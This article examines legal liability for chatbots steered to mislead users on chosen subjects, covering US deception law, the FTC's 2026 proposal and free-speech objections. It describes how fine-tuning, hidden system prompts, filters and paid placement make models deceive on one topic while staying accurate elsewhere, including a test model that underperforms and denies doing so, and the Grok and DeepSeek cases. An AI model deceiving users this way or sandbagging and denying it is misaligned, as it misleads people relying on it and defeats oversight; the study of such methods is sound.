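# Legal liability for chatbots made to deceive on chosen subjects

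## How a chatbot comes to mislead on one subject, and who is involved

Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next words. Companies usually train the model further, write standing instructions for it and filter its answers, mostly to make it more useful or less dangerous. The same methods let a company make a chatbot mislead people about one subject while it still answers correctly about others. Much of the relevant law is older than chatbots, including rules on deceptive selling, defamation, defective products and online platforms. The European Union added its AI Act in 2024. Several companies are usually involved in one chatbot, and these laws do not all apply to the same ones.

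### What counts as selective deception

Selective deception occurs when someone makes a chatbot mislead users on a chosen subject while it answers accurately on others. It is a form of steering, which means using training, instructions or filters to change a model's answers toward an aim the user did not set. A bank that limits its assistant to banking questions, for example, steers it without misleading anyone.

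The last part of the definition, that someone made it so, separates selective deception from hallucination, which is a false statement that a model produces without anyone having intended it. A single answer gives the user little evidence of which it is, because an accidental false warning about a medicine and a planted one can match word for word. A pattern may appear over many answers, since planted errors concentrate on one subject and lean in one direction. The intent must also belong to a person or a company. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, a test of six popular chatbots, defines disinformation as false content that someone spreads on purpose, and attributes that purpose to the person exploiting the system, not to the model.

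A chatbot that misleads on one subject is also different from one that is inaccurate in general. Users tend to find out that a weak model is unreliable, because it makes mistakes on every subject. But when a chatbot is right about nearly everything, users come to trust it, including on the one subject where it is wrong.

A user who is refused an answer usually knows it and can look elsewhere. The line between refusing and misleading is not always clear, however, because a polite reply that avoids the question may pass for an answer. Disclosed bias also falls outside the definition. If a shop's assistant announces that it recommends only the shop's own brand, the customer knows, at least in principle, how far to trust the advice.

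A chatbot can also mislead without one false sentence, by leaving out the fact that would have changed the user's mind.

### Training a model to be wrong about one thing

Developers turn a general language model, called a base model, into a particular chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (February 2025), Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart measured how well fine-tuning can confine wrong answers to one subject. They built five training sets, each with 1,500 pairs of trivia questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and film. In each set, the 300 pairs on one subject gave misleading answers and the 1,200 pairs on the other four gave correct ones. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two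 Google models on these sets, then asked each fine-tuned model 100 new questions on every subject.

An answer counted as deceptive if it was wrong and the unaltered model had answered the same question correctly. This rule excludes questions the model could never answer, so the figures don't include general inaccuracy.

| Model | Deceptive answers on the chosen subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
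|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The gap appeared in every model and on every subject. Someone who asked one of these models a few general questions would have found it competent.

It is harder to judge how far the result carries over to a real product. The questions were trivia with short, checkable answers. The training also made the models' answers terse, which might make users of a commercial assistant suspicious, and nobody tested whether people believed the wrong answers. But the researchers did not tune their settings for the strongest effect, so the rates are not an upper limit. All four models date from 2024, and both companies have released several generations since.

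Newer work suggests that the basic finding still holds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published test models with hidden behaviours, all built on Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 Chinese model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one that answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming when asked. Another invents references when the subject is AI safety.

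Training can also make a model hold quite firmly to a single false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that treated one invented fact as true. The model generally kept asserting it, even when a second model argued against it over several turns. Models more easily abandoned claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A false safety warning about one medicine seems closer to the more plausible claims, though the experiment did not test that.

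There is some evidence that training a chatbot to deceive on one subject also affects its behaviour on others. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They then asked it unrelated open questions and counted the misaligned replies (roughly, those that were harmful or hostile). With mathematics, the share rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, with little loss of general ability. The effect was strongest where the model's internal signals still favoured the true answer. Medical material may be worse. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice showed wider misbehaviour.

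These experiments used training sets in which every answer was bad. The Stuttgart models that stayed accurate on other subjects were trained on four correct examples for each wrong one. We therefore don't know how much a chatbot carefully trained to mislead on one subject would also mislead on others. If the deception does spread, more users are exposed to it, but the scheme also becomes easier to notice.

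### Instructions, filters and paid placement

A system prompt can make a chatbot mislead with less effort than fine-tuning. It is a block of instructions that the company writes and the model receives before the user's first message, normally out of the user's sight. Vaugrante and colleagues also tested this method, with a plain instruction to mislead and stay consistent. On questions the models could otherwise answer, GPT-4o gave deceptive answers 53% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so 98% of the time. At the follow-up question, only about 8% of Llama's answers were still deceptive, against 73% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or said what it was doing. The instruction covered every subject, so this part of the study shows that some models will deceive when told to, but not whether they can limit the deception to chosen subjects.

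*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether hidden instructions could turn five leading models into sources of health disinformation. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that, under such instructions, well-known chatbots gave authoritative-sounding false answers with invented citations to real medical journals. The senior author, Ashley Hopkins, named financial gain among the likely motives for misuse.

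A filter is a program outside the model that checks the question or the answer and blocks or replaces it. Users can see a refusal when a filter returns an error message, but a filter that silently removes a warning from an otherwise good answer would mislead them.

Paid placement is another route, and the one with the most ordinary commercial motive. Google put advertising into its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested favouring certain airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. In a second experiment,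 the user asked for a particular unsponsored airline, and the models often brought up the sponsored one. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. The researchers found no false statement about price, duration or stopovers in any answer, so whatever was misleading lay in emphasis and omission.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on mostly different models in *Just Ask for a Table* and got a somewhat lower figure. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and alter, recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. That fell to 1% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Few travellers will think to ask for one, and a table would not help if training had changed the facts the model gives.

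The Stuttgart study left open whether people are actually deceived. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to answering that. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Among those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% did, and only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning to the persuading chatbot lowered the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure may therefore settle whether a company has deceived anyone without doing much to protect the customer. Choosing an e-book is a small decision, though,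 and people may be warier about medicine.

### Grok and DeepSeek

The best-known case of a changed system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI offers on X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

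xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. In the company's words, which Gizmodo quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI conceded that the change had got round its review process and promised checks on what its employees could alter. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes, and the prompts have since appeared in public on the code-sharing site GitHub.

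The public record only partly establishes intent. According to xAI, a person wrote an instruction to produce a particular political answer, which rules out hallucination as the cause. That person's identity and aim are not public, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved. xAI's word is also the only evidence that nobody in charge approved the change. The case is untypical because Grok raised the subject unasked, which exposed the change within hours. An instruction that took effect only when a user asked about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

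DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, has models that often refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them inaccurately. This pattern is well documented and the general motive is public, but no one outside the company has shown which internal decisions produced it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they missed the key facts. The figure was between 6% and 10% for the models from outside China, which roughly indicates how much ordinary gaps in knowledge contribute.

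Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers from Chinese models into those that dispute the question's premise, those that avoid the point and those that make something up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. If someone intended the model to give this false answer, it was effectively deceptive in a way that a refusal would not be.

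Other tests found the same tendency. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model gave stock nationalistic replies to questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and was generally factual elsewhere. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and its announcement also celebrates American dominance in AI, so it is not a disinterested source. The absolute rates are also modest. For one DeepSeek model and one set of questions, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that such narratives appeared in 5% of answers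 in English and 12% in Chinese.

The case for intent rests largely on Chinese law. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of services that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and other models was smaller on less sensitive questions, and that changing the language of the question mattered less than changing the model. Both findings count against censored training text as the full explanation. But Pan and Xu say their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the answers.

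A 2026 report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives another reason not to conclude from a pattern of political evasion alone that the company chose it. As Fortune (2026) describes the report, American models sometimes behaved as if authoritarian countries' speech limits applied to users elsewhere.

The slant can also persist when another company hosts the model. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that set off censorship in R1 and ran them on a related model, DeepSeek-V3, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In 12.92% of cases the answer was still a stock reply favourable to China that did not address the question. Microsoft supplied the service, but the tendency came with the model, which DeepSeek had trained.

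### The four roles and the pharmacy

Four roles recur in the law, and one company may hold several of them. The base-model provider trained and released the base model. The fine-tuner trained that model further, for itself or as a contractor. The host runs the model on its servers or distributes its files, but did not write the training examples. The deployer offers the chatbot to users under its own name. The EU AI Act uses its own terms and may class the same company as a "provider".

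xAI both trained Grok and offers it as a chatbot, so there is little doubt about which company to examine. In the Stuttgart experiment, the researchers were the fine-tuners, and OpenAI and Google provided the base models. When DeepSeek's model runs on Azure, DeepSeek is the provider and Microsoft is the host. A business that built a customer assistant on that model would be the deployer, and might pass on the model's slant without knowing.

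An invented case about health advice, a field where people rely on chatbots, shows all four separately. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

An online pharmacy that sells to customers in the European Union and the United States hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model as an assistant for its website. The pharmacy runs the assistant on a rented cloud service. The assistant answers accurately about doses, side effects and interactions, with one exception. On the pharmacy's orders, the contractor trained it to call a certain cheap generic drug for high blood pressure unsafe whenever a customer asks about it, and to recommend the pharmacy's own supplement. The drug is no less safe than its competitors. The pharmacy does not disclose the arrangement on its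 website, and neither the company that released the model nor the cloud company knows of it.

One customer buys the supplement instead of the generic and overpays by 40 euros. Another, who has taken the generic for years, stops taking it on the assistant's advice and has a stroke.

The pharmacy is the deployer, the contractor is the fine-tuner, the cloud company is the host, and the developer of the open-weight model is the base-model provider. Only the pharmacy and the contractor meant to mislead anyone. The assistant could not exist without what the other two supplied, and their legal obligations for supplying it vary a good deal between statutes.

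Regulators can sue or fine a company for misleading consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission does this under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Deceived users can sue for the money they lost or, like the customer who had the stroke, for physical injury. A third party that the chatbot falsely disparages, here the maker of the generic, can sue for harm to its reputation and sales. The customer who lost 40 euros would spend far more on suing than they could recover, so in practice they have to rely on a regulator or sue together with many other buyers.

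## When hidden steering is deception under US federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act does not define a deceptive practice. American lawyers still use the definition in the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception, a 1983 letter to Congress. In July 2026 the FTC proposed another statement, on companies that steer AI systems toward aims they hide from users. The 1983 definition is enough to cover a pharmacy whose assistant lies about a drug. The 2026 proposal is mostly about political slant, where the legal basis is much weaker.

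### The 1983 test

Under the FTC (1983) test, a practice is deceptive if it includes a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation or omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers buy or do. The agency need not prove that anyone believed the claim.

A representation can be express or implied. An express representation states its meaning directly, as when an assistant writes that a drug is unsafe. An implied one arises from how the parts of a message combine. For instance, Listerine mouthwash labels put a line about killing germs directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the label as a whole implied that the mouthwash protected against colds.

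The FTC can often find an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. When the meaning is less clear, it needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the words, such as a survey, expert testimony or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what it conveyed. In one case, FTC lawyers argued that buyers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska would assume Alaska natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this.

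An omission is deceptive if the missing information was necessary to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who knows it is not and says nothing deceives the buyer. Sellers do not, however, have to disclose everything a customer might find useful. This rule covers a chatbot that misleads only by leaving things out, and the outcome depends heavily on what its users had reason to expect.

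The second condition protects sellers from unreasonable readings of their claims. A baker may sell American-made pastry as "Danish" even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a seller addresses a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. It also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it.

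Puffery, exaggerated praise that ordinary customers do not take seriously, is generally safe. But the FTC rejected this defence for a television antenna whose seller called it an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to other inflated claims about the product. Opinions are also safe if they are honest and customers understand the basis for them. An opinion the speaker does not hold can be deceptive, and the agency generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. A pharmacy would therefore get little protection from having its assistant write "in our view" before a false warning.

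Disclaimers in small print usually fail because the FTC judges the overall impression. Many people read only the headline, and in a case against the grocery chain Giant Food, the agency found that very few readers, if any, would read the fine print. A seller may also have broken the law if a deceptive claim first drew the customer in, even if the customer learned the truth before paying.

Materiality is often the easiest condition to meet. The FTC presumes it for express claims, for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and for claims that the seller knew or should have known were false. It does not presume materiality for some implied claims, and it promises "special caution" in those cases in an endnote. Critics of the 2026 proposal rely on that endnote.

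None of the three conditions refers to motive. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, treats the point as settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The same test applies whether a company slants its answers to protect its reputation, satisfy a government, or make money. Intent still has some value as evidence, because a seller who meant to convey a false claim will find it hard to argue that nobody would have understood it that way or that nobody would have cared.

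### What the FTC proposed in 2026

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order directed the FTC to clarify how Section 5 applies to AI models. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the directive specifically covered state laws that require companies to alter accurate outputs. The FTC (2026) announced its draft on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the comment period closed on July 31. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

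A final version would not bind anyone directly. In a policy statement, an agency tells the public how it reads the law and whom it may sue, but it must still persuade a court. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP says such statements are normally the least binding form of guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments at all.

The FTC starts with advertising. In the draft, as Sayyed quotes it, the agency says AI companies have represented that their systems aim at the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It cites slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that users reasonably expect answers free of hidden aims, and cites a news report that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. By this reasoning, a company that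 steers its system toward an unexpected aim without telling users has probably deceived them.

This is a new use of Section 5. The FTC's earlier work on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out. The new theory also covers a product that works well but serves an aim the customer does not know about, which fairly describes selective deception.

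The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. It also exempts refusals to produce material that the Constitution does not protect, and restrictions a company imposes for cybersecurity. In a footnote, it distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations caused by the technology's limitations. Sayyed calls this distinction a sensible limit and wants the agency to expand it.

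The exemption for hallucinations fits the theory, because companies promise only to aim for accuracy and an accidental error does not break that promise. It fits the 1983 test less well when the error is a claim about something for sale, because Section 5 does not require intent. If the pharmacy's assistant had invented its warning about the generic by accident, customers would have been just as likely to believe it and switch products. The pharmacy would be far less blameworthy, and the FTC might well not pursue it, but the footnote would not obviously protect it.

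A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that companies would have to disclose, repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) adds that the disclosure must be strong enough to overcome any contrary impression from marketing or product design. A company that advertises its chatbot as a neutral expert would therefore need a more prominent notice than one that sells it as a partisan debating companion.

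### Slogans, examples and the meaning of accuracy

Several critics doubt that the promise exists. Sayyed regards much of the quoted marketing as puffery, too vague to be true or false. He argues that if the FTC believes consumers take a specific promise from it, the 1983 statement requires the agency to produce surveys or similar evidence for each company. He adds that people who rely on a chatbot's answers without checking them may have no view about how its maker trained it. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), a Techdirt article, Keith Fentonmiller complains that the agency has not identified one false advertisement or one deceived consumer.

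The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) points out that the quoted slogans differ. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers can compare the products and choose between them. The trade group ACT likewise wants the agency to judge expectations by each product's purpose, audience and surrounding claims.

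These objections seem right about a single promise attributed to a whole industry, but they are weaker against a particular company. "Accurate" is much closer to a factual claim than "thinking partner" is. The FTC could also allege a promise that the company has not secretly built its product to give false answers on one subject, which is more modest than a promise of the best possible output. A survey would probably confirm that reasonable users expect at least that much, although the FTC might still have to commission one.

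Sayyed also cites the 1983 statement's passage on cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate. The FTC looks closely before bringing cases over such products, because sellers who depend on repeat business have little reason to lie. Many chatbots are cheap and constantly used, but a planted error on one subject is hard for a customer to evaluate. Few participants in the e-book experiment noticed any bias, and Sayyed grants that some outputs are easier to check than others. The passage should therefore carry little weight in cases of selective deception.

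The complaint about one-sided examples is stronger. The draft's examples of improper aims include "equity", the correction of "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed notes that a user whose request triggers an undisclosed safety rule is also steered away from what they wanted. He argues that if hidden steering is deceptive, it is deceptive whatever its politics, unless evidence shows that consumers expect one kind and not the other.

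Part of the exemption for safety measures can be defended on ordinary principles, because an open refusal rarely misleads anyone. A silent change to the answer can't be defended this way, whether its aim is safety or equity. The FTC would do better to distinguish open refusals from silent changes than good motives from bad ones, since motive is irrelevant under its own test.

The three digital-rights groups expect uneven enforcement as well. They contrast the administration's hostility to Anthropic with its treatment of xAI. They write that neither the FTC nor the administration had investigated or penalised xAI over the steering of Grok, including the "white genocide" answers. Under the 1983 test, the political direction of those answers would not excuse them. xAI's claim that the prompt change was unauthorised may affect who is to blame, but it would not make the answers less misleading.

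The draft also fails to define accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems. The three digital-rights groups explain that developers make a base model useful as an assistant partly by training it on human judgments about which answers are better, and those judgments contain values. There is no earlier, neutral version of the chatbot that a regulator could order the company to restore.

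This shows that the FTC cannot measure steering as a departure from some natural state of the model, but it does not show that a regulator can never identify a false answer. Sayyed distinguishes factual queries, where accuracy is a meaningful standard, from advice about a marriage or a judgment on a disputed historical question, where many answers are defensible. He would limit the theory to what someone can verify, such as whether a system obeyed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. This narrower theory would answer most of the objection and still cover planted false answers like those in the Stuttgart experiment.

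### The First Amendment

The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, is the most serious obstacle to the proposal. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, also raises it in its comment. Critics rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social-media companies moderate posts. The Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show and how to show them as the platform's own expression. It also said the government may not "un-bias" private speech that it considers unbalanced. The three digital-rights groups argue that training and instructing a chatbot involves the same kind of choice.

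The groups ask readers to imagine the policy applied to newspapers. An agency finds that newspapers have promised to aim at the truth, and it orders any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or carry a prominent notice. Most Americans would call that censorship. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against what chatbots tell users about climate change or vaccines.

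*Moody* does not settle the matter, because the Court did not consider chatbots and Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, left open whether a company that hands such choices to a language model is still expressing anything. The First Amendment has also long excluded false or misleading advertising from its protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a March 2026 case about talk therapy, the Supreme Court again listed fraud among the few traditional categories where governments have more freedom to regulate content. Falsehood alone is not such a category, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

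The three digital-rights groups accept much of this, including that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injury, and that deception law may apply to a company that says its product does one thing while secretly designing it to do another. Their newspaper analogy would also be weaker if the paper had secretly sold its medical column to a supplement maker. The FTC's policy on disguised advertising is expressly limited to commercial speech (FTC, 2016). A chatbot answering a history question is usually not selling anything, so the agency would have to base its case on how the company had marketed the chatbot.

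That case is narrower than some passages of the draft suggest. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, stresses that the FTC must still prove a material misrepresentation or omission, and that the FTC's past AI cases concerned claims about the products. The FTC can ask a company to stop making a claim it can show is deceptive, but it would be regulating opinion if it could show only that the chatbot's answers lean left or right.

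Requiring disclosure raises a separate constitutional problem. Under *Zauderer* (1985) and *NIFLA* (2018), the government may generally require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but it has much less power to make them speak on contested matters. Sayyed thinks the draft could survive a constitutional challenge if the FTC asks only for an accurate description of a system's objectives. It would be vulnerable if it made a company adopt the government's view that the company had put "ideology" ahead of its users. The three groups see the requirement as a forced confession of belief.

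In the pharmacy's case, a factual notice is easy to tell from an accusation. "This assistant recommends our own products first" is a fact, while a notice that a chatbot "suppresses accuracy in the service of equity" is an accusation that the chatbot's maker may sincerely reject.

As an alternative, the three groups suggest that a law could require companies to publish their system prompts. These prompts are already written, so companies would not have to describe their own values. In one 2026 study, 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publication might have exposed the instruction behind Grok's answers sooner, but it would not expose the pharmacy's deception, because the false warning came from fine-tuning and need not appear in the prompt.

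The draft's vagueness makes these problems worse. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so developers may change lawful answers to avoid one. The three groups call this jawboning, meaning official pressure that makes private companies do what the government could not order. The Supreme Court has held that informal threats from a state commission can amount to censorship, but it is uncertain whether this draft goes that far.

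### The claim to displace Colorado's law

The FTC also uses the draft to argue that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Its main example is Colorado, which it says apparently coerces companies into altering their models' outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. The FTC reasons that federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it, and Section 5 forbids deception, so a state may not require a company to deceive its customers.

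The principle is sound, but the agency has not shown that Colorado's law requires deception. The law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to the three digital-rights groups, developers must supply documentation, and companies using the systems must notify the people affected. The law also divides fault between developers and those companies when someone sues for discrimination under existing state law. It does not cover AI systems that are not intended for such decisions.

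Even if a state required a company to change its outputs, the company could make the change and tell its customers. Sayyed points out that, by the FTC's own account, this disclosure satisfies Section 5, so the company could obey both laws. If the state's demand violates free speech, a court can strike it down on that ground. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, credit the FTC with drawing attention to free-speech problems in state laws. Their comment also addresses what happens to innovation and expression when federal regulators decide which models are accurate.

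The claim that the FTC's statement can override state law is the least convincing part of the draft, and the document's form as a policy statement weakens it further. Courts decide whether federal law displaces state law, and they give little weight to an agency's informal opinion. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, published a policy statement on open access to the internet, and it later tried to hold the cable company Comcast to those principles. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no power that Congress has withheld. Executive Order 14365 also calls separately for legislation to override state laws, which would probably not be needed if the FTC's statement could do so.

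Some commenters defend the project's aim. The think tank FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical questions. Sayyed agrees that people who make important decisions with a chatbot deserve to know if its designers gave it a materially different purpose. But he thinks the existing rules are flexible enough to deal with that, and the pharmacy example suggests he is right.

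### The pharmacy and the political chatbot

A company can mislead a chatbot's users by making false claims about a product through the chatbot, or about the chatbot itself. The pharmacy does the first when its assistant calls the generic unsafe. Assuming the law treats the assistant's words as the pharmacy's own, that answer is a sales claim. The FTC then does not have to prove what customers think about AI in general or find an implied promise in a slogan.

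The claim is express and false, so it meets the first condition. The FTC also counts an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the seller lacks evidence for it, so the agency could add that the pharmacy had no reasonable basis for the warning. The second condition is met too. The assistant addresses people with high blood pressure on a pharmacy's website and is right about doses and interactions, so a reasonable patient would take its warning seriously. Materiality follows from the claim's subject, which is safety, and from the pharmacy's knowledge that the claim was false.

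The FTC could bring its case before either customer came to harm, although the 40-euro overpayment and the stroke would show why the claim mattered. It might also use Section 12 of the Act, which prohibits false advertisements likely to induce people to buy food, drugs, devices or cosmetics. It is debatable whether a chatbot's private reply is an "advertisement", but Section 5 does not require one.

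A prominent notice that the assistant favours the pharmacy's own products would cure only part of the deception. Customers could then discount its recommendation of the supplement, but they would have no reason to discount its false warning that a drug is dangerous. To correct the false warning, the pharmacy would have to tell customers that it was untrue, which would defeat the purpose of giving it.

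The FTC would have a harder case if, instead of disparaging the generic, the assistant left it out when customers asked about treatments. If a customer asked for the cheapest suitable drug, the omission would make the answer misleading. If the customer asked only what the pharmacy recommends, the agency might need a survey to show that people expected a complete list. Much paid placement is likely to raise the same uncertainty, because the statements can all be true.

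A general chatbot with a political slant usually presents the second kind of case. Suppose it consistently describes one party's tax policy as a failure. Economists may disagree, so the FTC could not easily prove the description false. The user has bought nothing because of it, except perhaps a subscription to the chatbot. The agency would have to show that the company had promised balance or accuracy, that users understood this as a promise, and that it affected their choice of chatbot. The constitutional objections would also apply in full.

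An answer on a political subject can be a matter of fact rather than opinion. For example, anyone can check that Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist. The FTC could easily prove that falsehood, but it would still have to connect it to a claim the company used to sell or promote its product. In the drug example, by contrast, the false statement and the sale occur in the same conversation.

Of the four companies behind the pharmacy's assistant, the pharmacy is the clear target under Section 5. The contractor knowingly built the deception but made no claim to customers, so the FTC would need a legal theory that covers suppliers of the means of deception. The base-model provider and the cloud company neither made the claim nor knew of it. The 2026 proposal would not obviously change their position, because it concerns what companies that market AI systems lead their own customers to expect.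 ACT asks the FTC to go further in the developers' favour and state that liability should rest mainly with whoever misuses the technology. The two customers cannot sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it.

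## Federal and state cases against AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission has brought many AI cases under Section 5, almost all of them over what companies said about their products in advertisements. But in 2026 several state attorneys general sued chatbot makers partly over what the chatbots themselves told people. None of the states' suits against OpenAI has reached judgment yet.

### False claims about AI products

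Five cases brought since 2024 show what the FTC usually pursues. All five companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

| Company and product | What the company claimed | What the FTC alleged | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, online legal service | It could do the work of a human lawyer | The company never tested this | $193,000 |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | The scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and stopped people carrying harmless items | None |
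| IntelliVision, facial recognition | The software had no racial or gender bias and had learned from millions of faces | The company lacked evidence on bias and had used images of about 100,000 people | None |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text | None |
| Air AI, conversational AI and business opportunities | Buyers would probably earn substantial income and could get refunds | The earnings claims had no support and the refund promises were false | $18 million judgment |

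The orders mostly control what the companies may say. DoNotPay may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer, and it had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. IntelliVision needs reliable tests before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. In one school, its scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone later used to stab a student. After staff raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half the alarms were false.

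DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that Workado said it had developed its detector on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had learned mainly to classify academic writing. The detector therefore worked better on one kind of text than on others, and customers did not know. This somewhat resembles selective deception, except that nobody had made the tool fail on purpose. Workado can keep selling the same detector if the company describes it honestly.

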